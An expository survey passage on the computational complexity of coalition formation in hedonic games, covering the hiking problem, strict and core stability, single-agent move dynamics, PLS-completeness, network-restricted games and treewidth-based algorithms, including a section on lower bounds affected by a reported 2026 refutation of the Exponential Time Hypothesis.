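The **hiking problem** is to split people into groups for a hike so that everyone is in a group of a size they accept. Each person accepts a range of sizes, such as three to six. If each person may instead accept any set of sizes, the problem becomes Darmann and colleagues' NP-complete problem, which stays hard even if nobody accepts more than two sizes. If everyone accepts only one size, the problem is easy, because we only need to check that, for example, the number of people who want groups of four is divisible by four.

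*Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* (Lenzner, Reiffenhäuser and colleagues, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each person accepts a range of group sizes. The algorithm first limits the divisions it needs to consider. Suppose Ann accepts groups of two or three, Bob accepts groups of two to five, and Ann is in a group of three while Bob is in a group of two. They can swap places and both still be satisfied. We can therefore assume that whenever two people could swap like this, the one with the lower upper limit is in the smaller group.

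If the person with the highest upper limit is in a group of size s, then everyone whose lower limit is at most s must be in a group of size at most s, and everyone else must be in a larger one. These two sets of people never share a group, so the algorithm can repeat the step for each set separately. It tries every possible s and stores the answers to smaller problems to avoid solving any of them twice. It must also track whether the group of size s still has a free place.

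The same approach finds the smallest number of people who must stay at home so that everyone else can be satisfied. Ranges would not matter for core stability alone, because a core-stable partition always exists when agents approve some groups and reject others. One can be found by repeatedly forming any group that all its members approve until none is left, then leaving each remaining agent alone. A strict-core partition may not exist, and Peters proved that deciding whether one does is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when agents describe the groups they approve with logical formulas.

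**The strict core of enemy-oriented games** may be empty. Woeginger suspected that deciding whether it is empty could be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but an algorithm described by Durand and colleagues makes this unlikely. For each group size k, from largest to smallest, the algorithm finds every group of k mutual friends among the remaining agents and removes all their members. The strict core is non-empty exactly when, for every k, the agents removed at that step can be divided into groups of k mutual friends.

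In a row of people who are friends only with their immediate neighbours, everyone belongs to a pair of friends and nobody to a larger group of mutual friends, so the strict core is non-empty only if the number of people is even. The algorithm uses the answers to a polynomial number of NP questions. If the problem were Σ₂ᵖ-complete, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ could be solved this way, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

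**Wonderfully stable partitions** are a stricter version of the same idea. Everyone must be in a group of mutual friends as large as any such group that contains them. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 are mutual friends and 4 is friends only with 3. The partition {123, 4} is in the strict core, but it is not wonderfully stable, because 4 could have been in a pair with 3.

Woeginger showed that very few NP questions are enough to decide whether a wonderfully stable partition exists. The first questions find the sum, over all agents, of the size of the largest group of mutual friends that each belongs to. For 100 agents, this total is at most 10,000, so 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to find it by repeatedly halving the range. One more question determines whether some partition into groups of mutual friends reaches this total.

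Rey, Rothe, Schadrack and Schend proved that this problem and the strict-core problem are both DP-hard, in an article that is also a chapter of Schadrack's *A User's Theory* (2019). A problem is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when one NP question has the answer "yes" and another has the answer "no". An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly ten members, which is true when there is a group of ten and no group of eleven. The exact complexity of wonderfully stable partitions was still open according to *Complexity of Stability* (2019).

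### Altruistic agents

In altruistic hedonic games, agents also care how happy their friends in the same group are. An agent's own value for a group is n times its number of friends there minus its number of enemies (the friend-oriented rule). Kerkmann and colleagues distinguish three degrees of altruism. Agents may put their own value first and use their friends' values only to break ties, treat both equally, or put their friends' values first. Each degree can use either the average or the minimum of these values, which gives six versions.

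Suppose five agents have the friendships 12, 13, 23, 24, 34 and 45. The table compares the group of all five with the group 1234 when agents treat everyone equally and look at the minimum.

| Agent | Own value, all five | Own value, 1234 | Minimum with friends, all five | Minimum with friends, 1234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

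If agents consider only their own values, agent 4 does not want to leave its friend 5. But 5 has three enemies in the group of five and a value of only 2, which lowers agent 4's minimum. Agents only consider friends in their own group, so altruism gives agent 4 a reason to leave 5. The coalition 1234 then blocks the group of five. If agents use the average instead, 1234 does not block, because 2 and 3 would be worse off.

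Kerkmann and colleagues proved that checking whether a partition is core-stable is coNP-complete for the two versions in which agents put themselves first. Rothe and Schlotter proved the same for the other four in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (November 2025). Their proofs turn the problem of finding k people in a network who are all friends with one another into that of finding a blocking coalition. Each person and each friendship in the network becomes an agent, with further agents to connect them. Members of a blocking coalition need friends who themselves have enough friends, but some members gain only if the coalition is small.

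Under these requirements, each person in the coalition must have at least k − 1 friendships there, but the size limit allows only k people and k(k − 1)/2 friendships, so the k people must all be friends with one another. Rothe and Schlotter leave open how hard it is to decide whether a core-stable partition exists in altruistic games and to verify strict core stability.

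## What happens when agents move one at a time?

An agent moving alone can only join an existing coalition or form a coalition of its own, so a computer can easily check whether a partition is Nash-stable or individually stable. The harder questions are whether a stable partition exists, how to find one, and whether agents who move whenever they gain will ever reach one.

### Games in which someone always moves

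A game with only two agents may lack a Nash stable partition. In the earlier example, a man wants to marry a woman who would rather be alone. As an additively separable game, in which he values her at 1 and she values him at −1, this is sometimes called the stalker game. Bullinger, in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, calls it a run-and-chase situation and notes that it occurs in most classes of hedonic games.

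That game still has an individually stable partition, but Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that some additively separable games do not. The five agents around a table, who value their left-hand neighbour at 2, their right-hand neighbour at 1 and the others at −4, are an example. As with the core, only the five partitions into two pairs of neighbours and one lone agent need checking. Here agent 2 sits to the right of agent 1, agent 3 to the right of agent 2, and so on:

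| Pairs | Alone | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 45 | 1 | 2 leaves 3 for 1 |
| 12 and 45 | 3 | 4 leaves 5 for 3 |
| 12 and 34 | 5 | 1 leaves 2 for 5 |
| 34 and 15 | 2 | 3 leaves 4 for 2 |
| 23 and 15 | 4 | 5 leaves 1 for 4 |

The fifth move leads back to the first partition. In each row, nobody else wants to move, so the agents go round forever.

### Symmetric values

In both examples, agents value each other differently. If an additively separable game is symmetric, it always has a Nash-stable partition. To see this, let W(π) be the sum of v(i, j) over all pairs of agents who share a coalition in π. When agent i leaves coalition S for coalition T, only the pairs that contain i change, so

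W(π′) − W(π) = Σ v(i, j) over j in T − Σ v(i, j) over the other members j of S.

The right-hand side is agent i's gain. Agents move only if they gain, so every move increases W. There are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end, and they can only end at a Nash-stable partition, which is also individually stable. Game theorists call W a potential function.

Suksompong extends the proof to subset-additive games in which every set of agents has the same value for all its members. His example is a police department whose officers work in teams within their subdivision. W is then the sum of the values of all the teams in all the subdivisions.

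Banerjee and colleagues' symmetric game with six agents has an empty core, but it must have a Nash-stable partition. One is {123, 56, 4}, with W = 7 + 6 + 5 + 7 = 25:

| Agent | Value now | Best value after moving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11, by joining 56 |
| 2 | 13 | 0, by going alone |
| 3 | 11 | 7, by joining 4 |
| 4 | 0 | −18, by joining 56 |
| 5 | 7 | 6, by joining 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 0, by going alone |

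The coalition 345 still blocks this partition, because agent 3 would get 12, agent 4 would get 13 and agent 5 would get 11. Their move produces the partition {345, 12, 6}, where W is again 18 + 7 = 25. The three movers gain 18 in total, but the agents they leave behind, 1, 2 and 6, lose 18 in total, so the potential argument doesn't rule out a cycle of group moves.

### Finding a partition that must exist

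The proof can be turned into a method by starting from any partition and letting agents move until nobody wants to. If all values are whole numbers, each move increases W by at least 1. With 100 agents and values from −10 to 10, W lies between −49,500 and 49,500, so at most 99,000 moves are possible. But a value of one million takes only seven digits to write, so the possible range of W can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

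Such problems belong to the complexity class PLS (polynomial local search). Every candidate solution has a score, and a computer can quickly find a small change that improves the score if there is one. The task is to find a candidate that no small change improves. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in PLS, which are called PLS-complete. Gairing and Savani proved in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015) that finding a Nash-stable partition of a symmetric game is PLS-complete. PLS-complete problems are probably not NP-hard, since their being NP-hard would imply NP = coNP.

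The proof for Nash stability starts from a PLS-complete problem in which everyone must join one of two parties and wants the largest total value from fellow members. It adds two agents whom everyone else values so highly that nobody will stay in a coalition that contains neither, but who value each other at an even larger negative number. Every Nash-stable partition then has exactly two coalitions, each containing one of the new agents, and these coalitions give a stable division into parties.

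Finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete, but the same proof does not work, because Gairing and Savani found a polynomial-time algorithm for games limited to two coalitions. They had to use games with more coalitions, built from party problems in which each agent dislikes at most one other. According to *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016), finding a Nash-stable partition remains PLS-complete even if the only groups allowed are single agents and groups that include one central agent.

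Finding a stable partition is easy if agents need permission to leave. Suppose each agent moves only to be alone or to join a group that it values positively. Such a group contains at least one friend, meaning an agent that it values positively. Because values are symmetric, neither will let the other leave. Each agent therefore moves at most twice, once to be alone and once to join a group with a friend.

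### Existence without symmetry

Without symmetry, deciding whether a Nash-stable or an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete for additively separable games. Sung and Dimitrov proved both problems hard, using four different positive values and one negative value in their proof for Nash stability. In *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022) proved that one positive and one negative value are enough, as long as the negative value is at least as large in absolute value as the positive one. This covers enemy-oriented games and games in which friends are worth 1 and enemies −1. They also proved hardness for friend-oriented games, which always have a core-stable partition that can be found in linear time.

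In a roommates problem, the agents always have a stable matching if they need permission only to leave. Bullinger proved that for additively separable games, deciding whether such a contractually Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. He uses a game by Sung and Dimitrov in which four agents have these values for one another:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
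| Agent 1's values | – | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Agent 2's values | −4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3's values | 0 | −4 | – | 1 |
| Agent 4's values | −4 | −4 | −4 | – |

Nobody gives agents 1, 2 or 3 a positive value, so nobody objects when they leave. If two of them share a group, one values the other at −4 and leaves, so a stable partition must put them in separate groups. If agent 4 is alone, any of them will join it. If agent 4 is with agent 1, agent 3 joins them to get a value of 1. This lowers agent 1's value to −3, so agent 1 leaves. Agent 2 then joins agents 3 and 4, which makes agent 3 leave, and agent 1 returns, which makes agent 2 leave. Agent 4 would always rather be alone, but someone in its group who wants it to stay always stops it from leaving. This cycle cannot happen with roommates, because a third person never joins a pair.

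Bullinger proves hardness using the exact cover problem, with a copy of this game representing each element. Only the agents who represent triples can stabilise a copy. Such an agent can keep agent 4 in its group, while agents 1 to 3 dislike it enough to stay away. A stable partition exists exactly when some of the triples cover every element once.

The table compares the four notions for additively separable games:

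| Notion | Without symmetry | With symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | NP-complete to decide existence | Always exists, PLS-complete to find |
| Individual stability | NP-complete to decide existence | Always exists, PLS-complete to find |
| Contractual Nash stability | NP-complete to decide existence | Always exists, polynomial time to find |
| Contractual individual stability | Always exists, polynomial time to find | Always exists, polynomial time to find |

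### How much consent is needed?

Requiring permission to join a group makes a large difference when agents can assign only a few different values. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe proved that if an additively separable game has at most one non-negative value, agents who move only with the consent of the group they join always reach an individually stable partition. The five agents around the table could keep moving because they had two positive values, 1 and 2.

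The proof uses a fact about group sizes that holds for any sequence of single moves. Suppose an agent moves from a group of size a to one that has size b after it arrives. Its own group size changes by b − a, the b − 1 agents it joins each gain a companion, and the a − 1 agents it leaves each lose one. If we add up the group sizes of all agents, the total changes by

(b − a) + (b − 1) − (a − 1) = 2(b − a).

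This total is between n, when everyone is alone, and n², when everyone is together. The changes in the movers' group sizes therefore add up to between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2, however long the sequence is.

Suppose each mover gains at least Δ. The b − 1 agents in the group it joins all agree to the move, so each values the newcomer at x, and together they gain x(b − 1). The a − 1 agents it leaves lose at most x(a − 1). The sum of all agents' values for their groups therefore grows by at least Δ + x(b − a) with each move, and by at least kΔ − x·n(n − 1)/2 after k moves. This sum has a maximum, so k is bounded. If friends are worth 1 and enemies −1, then Δ is at least 1 and the sum lies between −n(n − 1) and n(n − 1), so there are at most 2.5n(n − 1) moves, or 225 for ten agents.

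Unanimous consent lets a single member block an agent that everyone else wants to admit. Under majority consent, a group admits an agent if at least as many members gain from its arrival as lose from it. The group that the agent leaves may also have to approve the move by majority.

Fewer partitions are stable under majority consent, because it permits moves that a single veto would block. The proof above also fails. Suppose values are 1 and −1, and two members of a group of four welcome a newcomer while two dislike it. The newcomer gets in, and the four gain 0 in total, where unanimous consent would guarantee a gain of 4. Bullinger shows that a stable partition may not exist when either the group an agent joins or the group it leaves decides by majority, even under tight restrictions on the values. Deciding whether one exists is then computationally hard, but slightly tighter restrictions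 guarantee one that is easy to find.

With symmetric values, a stable partition always exists, whatever share of a group must agree to a move, because W still increases with every move. Gairing and Savani proved that finding one is PLS-complete if only members of the group that an agent wants to join vote on the move. If both groups vote and a move needs more than half of the votes in each, letting agents move leads to a stable partition in polynomial time.

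### When only group size matters

An anonymous game may have no individually stable partition. Bogomolnaia and Jackson gave an example with 63 agents. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, found one with 15 and conjecture that no smaller one exists. In this game, agents 3 and 4 form a pair and agents 5 to 15 form a group of eleven, while agents 1 and 2 keep moving, either to join one of these groups or to be alone. Deciding whether an anonymous game has an individually stable partition is NP-complete.

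Seven agents can go round in a circle even if an individually stable partition exists. In this version of an example by Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, group sizes that are not listed come last:

| Agents | Group sizes, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

| Partition | Next move | Size of the mover's group |
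|---|---|---|
| {12, 34, 567} | 2 joins 34 | 2 to 3 |
| {1, 234, 567} | 1 joins 567 | 1 to 4 |
| {234, 1567} | 2 joins 1567 | 3 to 5 |
| {34, 12567} | 1 joins 34 | 5 to 3 |
| {134, 2567} | 2 goes alone | 4 to 1 |
| {134, 2, 567} | 1 joins 2 | 3 to 2 |

The sixth move restores the first partition. Everyone who receives a newcomer prefers the larger group, so the group being joined consents to every move. Yet the partition {1, 356, 247} is individually stable, because agent 3 or agent 4 would reject anyone whose arrival made a group of four.

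Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that an individually stable partition exists if agents have single-peaked preferences over group sizes. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski proved that agents moving one at a time then always reach such a partition. If, in addition, no agent is indifferent between two sizes, the number of moves grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of agents.

Banerjee and colleagues' single-peaked game with seven agents has an empty core, but the partition {12347, 56} is individually stable. Agent 5 would like to join the group of five, but agent 7 refuses because the group is already its favourite size. Agents 1 to 4 could leave agent 7 and form a group of six with agents 5 and 6, and all six would gain, but the four would have to move together.

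### Couples who leave for each other

In a marriage market, the natural move is for two people to leave their partners for each other. In Tamura's example, such moves can cycle forever, but the example assumes that the two people left behind must marry each other.

If they become single instead, some sequence of moves always leads to a stable matching, as Roth and Vande Vate proved in 1990. Their proof builds up a set of people who have no partners outside it and among whom no two would leave their partners for each other. At each step:

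1. If a man outside the set and a woman inside it block the matching, he pairs with his favourite among the women inside who would leave their partners for him. Her former partner, if she had one, does the same, and so on. Each change makes a woman in the set better off, so the chain ends, and the newcomer can join the set. If the newcomer is a woman, the roles are reversed.
2. If there is no such pair, but two people outside the set block the matching, they get together and both join the set.

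The set grows with each step until no blocking pair is left. A badly chosen sequence of couples can still cycle. But if the next couple is chosen at random, and every blocking pair always has some minimum positive chance of being chosen, the process reaches a stable matching with probability 1. In 2004 Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue extended the result to the roommates problem with strict preferences, provided a stable matching exists.

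### Will the moves end?

In a hedonic game, agents who move one at a time may never reach a stable partition, even if one exists. Suppose agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, agent 2 values agent 3 at 1, and agent 3 values agent 1 at 1, with all other values 0. In a fractional game, each agent gets ⅓ when all three are together, so nobody leaves and the partition is individually stable.

If everyone starts alone, however, they never reach that partition. Suppose agent 1 joins agent 2 and gets ½. Agent 3 would like to join them, but agent 1 refuses because its value would fall to ⅓. Agent 2 gets nothing from agent 1, so it leaves to join agent 3. Agent 3 then leaves to join agent 1, and agent 1 leaves to join agent 2, which starts the cycle again. After the first move, no other moves are possible. If agents summed their values instead of averaging them, agent 1 would lose nothing by accepting a third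 member, and all three could end up together.

Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski found two kinds of fractional game in which moves with consent always end. In one, friendship is mutual, friends are worth 1, everyone else is worth 0, and all agents start alone. In the other, no chain of friendships leads back to where it began. They also showed that an individually stable partition always exists when there are two types of agent, such as red and blue, and each agent cares only about the share of red agents in its group. Even then, the moves may cycle.

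It is also hard to predict what will happen in a particular game. For anonymous games, fractional games, games with two types, and games in which agents only approve or disapprove of groups, Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski consider two questions about a given starting partition:

- Can some sequence of moves reach an individually stable partition? This is NP-hard.
- Does every sequence reach one? This is coNP-hard.

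The proofs attach small games that have no stable partition, or in which agents can cycle, to a larger game. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* uses this technique to prove a general theorem for additively separable and fractional games, covering nearly every notion of stability based on single moves. If even one game has no stable partition under one of these notions, it is computationally hard to decide whether the corresponding moves can end or must end.

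Under contractual individual stability, everyone affected by a move must agree to it, so every move increases the sum of all agents' values and the moves always end. In an additively separable game where everyone starts alone, the process can always end after a number of moves proportional to n. But agents who do not know which moves to choose may need exponentially many, and it is unclear how to find a short sequence efficiently.

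Limits on who can form a group may also help. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) studies games in which the members of a group must be connected in a network. If all the links go through one central agent, the number of moves before agents reach an individually stable partition is bounded. Nobody can join a group if doing so harms a member, so new arrivals never drive anyone out. After any departures from the starting group, only the central agent ever leaves a group, and only for one it likes better.

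### Limits on group size

Teachers who divide a class into project groups usually set a minimum and a maximum size. In October 2025, Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, studied what such limits do to single moves. With only a maximum, the results for additively separable games are:

| Notion | Groups of at most two | Maximum of three or more |
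|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | NP-complete to decide existence | NP-complete to decide existence |
| Individual stability | NP-complete to decide existence | NP-complete to decide existence |
| Contractual Nash stability | Always exists, polynomial time to find | NP-complete to decide existence |
| Contractual individual stability | Always exists, polynomial time to find | Always exists, polynomial time to find |

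The first column has the same pattern as the roommates problem. An algorithm can find a contractually Nash-stable partition into pairs and single agents by going through the agents in any order and letting each one who is still free pair with its favourite free agent, if it values that agent positively. Agents who choose have no better partner available later, and those they choose cannot leave without their partner's permission. With a maximum group size of three, however, a third agent can join a pair, as in the game with four agents above.

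Bullinger and colleagues corrected a 2013 algorithm by Aziz, Brandt and Seedig for contractual individual stability. In both algorithms, agents take turns founding a group with their friends or joining an existing one. The original did not account for agents who might prefer a group because of the friends they could bring along, so its result was not always stable.

When groups have a minimum size, stability can depend on whether an agent may leave a group that would then be too small. Suppose four students, one of them named Cat, must form groups of two or three. Cat and the others like each other, but the others are indifferent among themselves. The students can only split into two pairs. Either student in the pair without Cat would gain by joining her pair, and none of the other three would object. If students may make this move, no partition is even contractually individually stable,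 although values are symmetric. If they may not, every partition into pairs is stable.

If agents may leave only groups that stay large enough, symmetric games always have a Nash-stable partition, provided the size limits allow any partition at all. Limits of five to seven, for example, allow no partition of eight people. The proof applies the same potential argument to permitted partitions only. Without symmetry, only contractual individual stability is still guaranteed. Bullinger and colleagues give one polynomial-time algorithm for finding a partition with this stability when all values are non-zero and another for when none are negative.

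Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete whenever the maximum group size is at least four and larger than the minimum. The proof uses a run-and-chase situation, in which one agent wants to join everyone and everyone else avoids that agent. The others are safe only in full groups, which this agent cannot enter. With a maximum of four, a full group can consist of an agent representing a permitted triple and the agents representing its three elements, so finding safe groups for the others amounts to solving the exact cover problem. Bullinger and colleagues leave open the complexity for groups of two or three.

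## What can be done when a core-stable partition is missing or too hard to find?

Some hedonic games have no core-stable partition, and for additively separable games, deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These are worst-case results, so researchers have studied classes of games that are easier to handle, weaker versions of the core that agents can always achieve, and what happens in typical games.

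### Groups that must be connected

One easier kind of game is the one described earlier, in which a group can form only if links in a communication network connect its members. Igarashi and Elkind, in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, give the example of a parliament in which the left and the right can govern together only if the centre joins them. The parties value one another as follows:

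| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left's values | – | 1 | −2 |
| Centre's values | 2 | – | 0 |
| Right's values | 0 | 2 | – |

If the network has no cycles, a core-stable partition is guaranteed to exist, and an algorithm by Demange finds one. The algorithm picks any agent as the root, so that every other agent is below it.

1. Working up from the ends of the network, it finds each agent's favourite group among those that contain only the agent itself and agents below it. Every other member must do at least as well in this group as in its own favourite.
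2. Working down from the root, it forms the root's favourite group, then the favourite group of each agent directly below that one, and so on.

If the left is the root in the parliament, the right has nobody below it, so it can only be alone, which is worth 0. The centre also gets 0, whether it is alone or with the right. The left would get 1 with the centre and −1 with both other parties, so it joins the centre, and the right stays alone.

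The result is core-stable. Suppose that a connected group blocks it, and let i be the member closest to the root. Everyone in the group would be better off than now, and nobody is now worse off than in their favourite group from the first step. The blocking group was therefore one of i's options in that step, so i cannot prefer it to its favourite, which contradicts the assumption that i would be better off. The right would still like to join the government, and no partition of this game is Nash-stable.

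Demange's algorithm may have to look at every connected group. Thirty agents in a row have 465 connected groups, because each group is an unbroken stretch of the row, determined by its first and last members. If the thirty agents instead form a star, with one central agent linked to each of the other 29 and no other links, there are 536,870,941.

Igarashi and Elkind prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding core-stable partitions when the communication network is a star would imply P = NP, even if preferences are enemy-oriented and friendship is mutual. Such an algorithm could find a largest group of mutual friends among any set of agents. Their proof adds a central agent who is everyone's friend and lets the others communicate only through it, so any group of two or more must include the central agent. In a core-stable partition, the central agent's group must consist of the central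 agent and a largest group of mutual friends, because otherwise the central agent and such a group would break away together.

An individually stable partition is much easier to find. Igarashi and Elkind find one on any network without cycles, whatever the preferences, using at most on the order of n⁴ comparisons. Agents choose in turn, starting from the ends of the network. Each agent either stays alone or joins the best group directly below it that will accept it. Agents directly below the new group may then join too, if they gain and its members agree. If the network has a cycle, some preferences leave no individually stable partition.

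A network without cycles also has a partition that is both core-stable and individually stable. Demange's algorithm finds one if ties are first broken in favour of larger groups. A group that was indifferent to a newcomer then prefers to have it, so any move that would violate individual stability also produces a blocking coalition.

For additively separable games, the two extreme shapes compare as follows:

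| Notion | Agents in a row | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Polynomial time | NP-hard to find |
| Strict core | Left open | NP-hard to decide existence |
| Nash stability | Polynomial time | NP-complete to decide existence |
| Individual stability | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Igarashi and Elkind also propose a stability notion between the last two, in which a newcomer needs consent only from the members it is linked to. For example, a young researcher applying to a university mainly has to convince the people who would supervise her. On star graphs, this notion is as hard to handle as Nash stability.

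### Treewidth

A network can also represent agents' opinions of each other instead of communication. In an additively separable game where any group can form, two agents are linked if at least one gives the other a non-zero value. A group that is not connected can split into its connected parts without changing any agent's value. The guarantee for communication networks without cycles therefore applies here too, so the game has a core-stable partition if its network of opinions has no cycles.

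Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis study networks that are close to having no cycles, assuming symmetric values, in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024; journal version 2026). The usual measure of this closeness is **treewidth**, which is defined by covering the network with overlapping sets of agents, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Any two linked agents must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given agent must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest.

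A tree has treewidth 1, and a network in which all n agents are linked to each other has treewidth n − 1. A ring of five agents has treewidth 2, since the bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5} cover all five links.

The agents in a bag separate those on one side of it from those on the other, so an algorithm can process the tree one bag at a time and store only information about the current bag. To check whether a partition is core-stable, it stores which members of the bag would join a breakaway group and how much each would get from the agents already processed.

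In the table, t is the treewidth, Δ is the largest number of links any agent has, and w is the largest absolute value. The running times omit a factor polynomial in the input length.

| Problem | Running time |
|---|---|
| Check whether a partition is core-stable, no cycles | Linear |
| Check whether a partition is core-stable | (Δw)^O(t) |
| The same, for values of any size | 2^O(Δt) |
| Decide whether a core-stable partition exists | 2^(2^O(Δt)) |
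| Decide whether a Nash-stable partition exists | (Δt)^O(Δt) |

The algorithm in the third row improves on one by Peters that takes 2^O(Δ²t) steps. It uses the fact that an agent with Δ links has only 2^Δ possible sets of neighbours in its group, and so at most 2^Δ possible values, however large the individual numbers are.

Low treewidth alone is not enough to make checking a partition easy. Hanaka and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete even if every link involves one of the same two agents. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 16. The game has one agent for each number a, who gives agent x the value a + 0.1 and agent y the value −a. Agents x and y value each other at 16.1. In the partition being checked, x is with a partner worth 24, y is with a partner worth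 8, and the number agents are alone.

Agent x would leave its partner only to join y and number agents whose numbers add up to at least 8. Agent y would leave only if those numbers add up to at most 8. Each number agent would gain 0.1. A coalition therefore blocks the partition exactly when some of the numbers add up to half the total, as 3 and 5 do. With 3, 5 and 10, no selection adds up to 9, so the partition is core-stable.

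This proof needs very large numbers, since the division problem is easy for small ones. If the values are bounded, the running time in the second row of the table is polynomial for each fixed t, but the power of n grows with t. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** if the power of n stays the same and only the factor multiplying it grows with the parameter. Hanaka and colleagues give evidence that checking a partition is not fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth, even if all values are 1, −1 or 0. If it were, finding k mutual friends in a network would also be fixed-parameter tractable with k as the parameter, which researchers think is very unlikely.

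Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is harder still. It remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if every link involves one of the same twelve agents. Peters showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in t and Δ together, using a general theorem that does not give an explicit running time. Hanaka and colleagues give an explicit algorithm, which turns the question into a logical formula stating that there is a partition for which every possible coalition has a member who would not gain by joining it.

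The algorithm replaces the word "every" with a list of all the ways a breakaway group could include agents in or next to a bag, of which there are about 2^(Δt). Each one becomes a variable in an ordinary satisfiability problem, which takes time exponential in the number of variables per bag, so the running time is doubly exponential. For t = 2 and Δ = 3, ignoring constants, 2^(Δt) is 64 but 2^(2^(Δt)) is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

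### Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hanaka and colleagues showed that two exponents are necessary if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying logical clauses with three terms each.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's algorithm, presented in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts the solutions.

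Two of the lower bounds for additively separable games lose their support:

- Hanaka and colleagues had ruled out any algorithm for core stability that is less than double-exponential in t, even if every agent has few links.
- Hanaka and Lampis, in *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (2022), had shown that (Δt)^O(Δt) is essentially the best possible running time for Nash stability.

The algorithms themselves are unaffected, and nobody has yet found faster ones. But no proof now rules them out under the ETH.

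The double-exponential bound for core stability can probably be justified without the ETH. The proof under the ETH requires turning a formula with n variables into a game whose treewidth is at most proportional to log n. A less than double-exponential algorithm for core stability would then solve 3-SAT with an exponent smaller than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, whereas the exponent in the new 3-SAT algorithms is still almost n. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) similarly argues that beating a double-exponential bound for another problem would give a faster 3-SAT algorithm than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

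According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, remains plausible. It rules out, roughly, any 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is n^c with c < 1, which would be enough to support the lower bound for the core. The bound for Nash stability is less secure, because it separates running times whose exponents differ by little more than a logarithmic factor. An algorithm for Nash stability slightly faster than (Δt)^O(Δt) is now a real possibility.

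Results about fixed-parameter tractability rest on a different assumption, that finding k mutual friends is not fixed-parameter tractable. The ETH would have implied this assumption, but the failure of the ETH does not refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the assumption to recover several bounds that previously relied on the ETH, for problems on networks and set systems.

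The NP-, PLS-, PPAD- and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness results do not depend on the ETH. They compare the difficulty of problems with one another, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far from polynomial. The refutation also doesn't help anyone compute a stable partition today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

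### Ignoring large breakaway groups

One option is to relax core stability by ruling out only small blocking coalitions, since large groups find it hard to organise a breakaway. A partition is **q-size core-stable** if no coalition of at most q agents blocks it. With n agents, checking whether a partition meets this condition takes about n^q steps.

Hanaka and colleagues give evidence that the power of n must grow with q, even if all links have the same value. They also prove that deciding whether a q-size core-stable partition exists is NP-complete for every fixed q of three or more, even with symmetric values.

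For q = 2 and symmetric values, a solution always exists. The earlier method of pairing the agents who value each other most finds one, as long as it leaves the other agents alone once only negative values remain. Demeulemeester and Peters show that no pair blocks the result, regardless of how a group's value depends on its size. The guarantee does not extend to q = 3, because in the six-agent game of Banerjee and colleagues, every partition has a blocking coalition of at most three agents, whether agents judge a group by the sum or the average of their values for its members.

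### Ignoring small gains

Leaving a group usually has drawbacks, so agents may not leave for a slight improvement. A partition is **k-improvement core-stable** if no coalition could give every member more than k times their current value. Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli introduced this relaxation and the limit on size in 2021, for fractional games. They showed that every symmetric fractional game has a 2-improvement core-stable partition.

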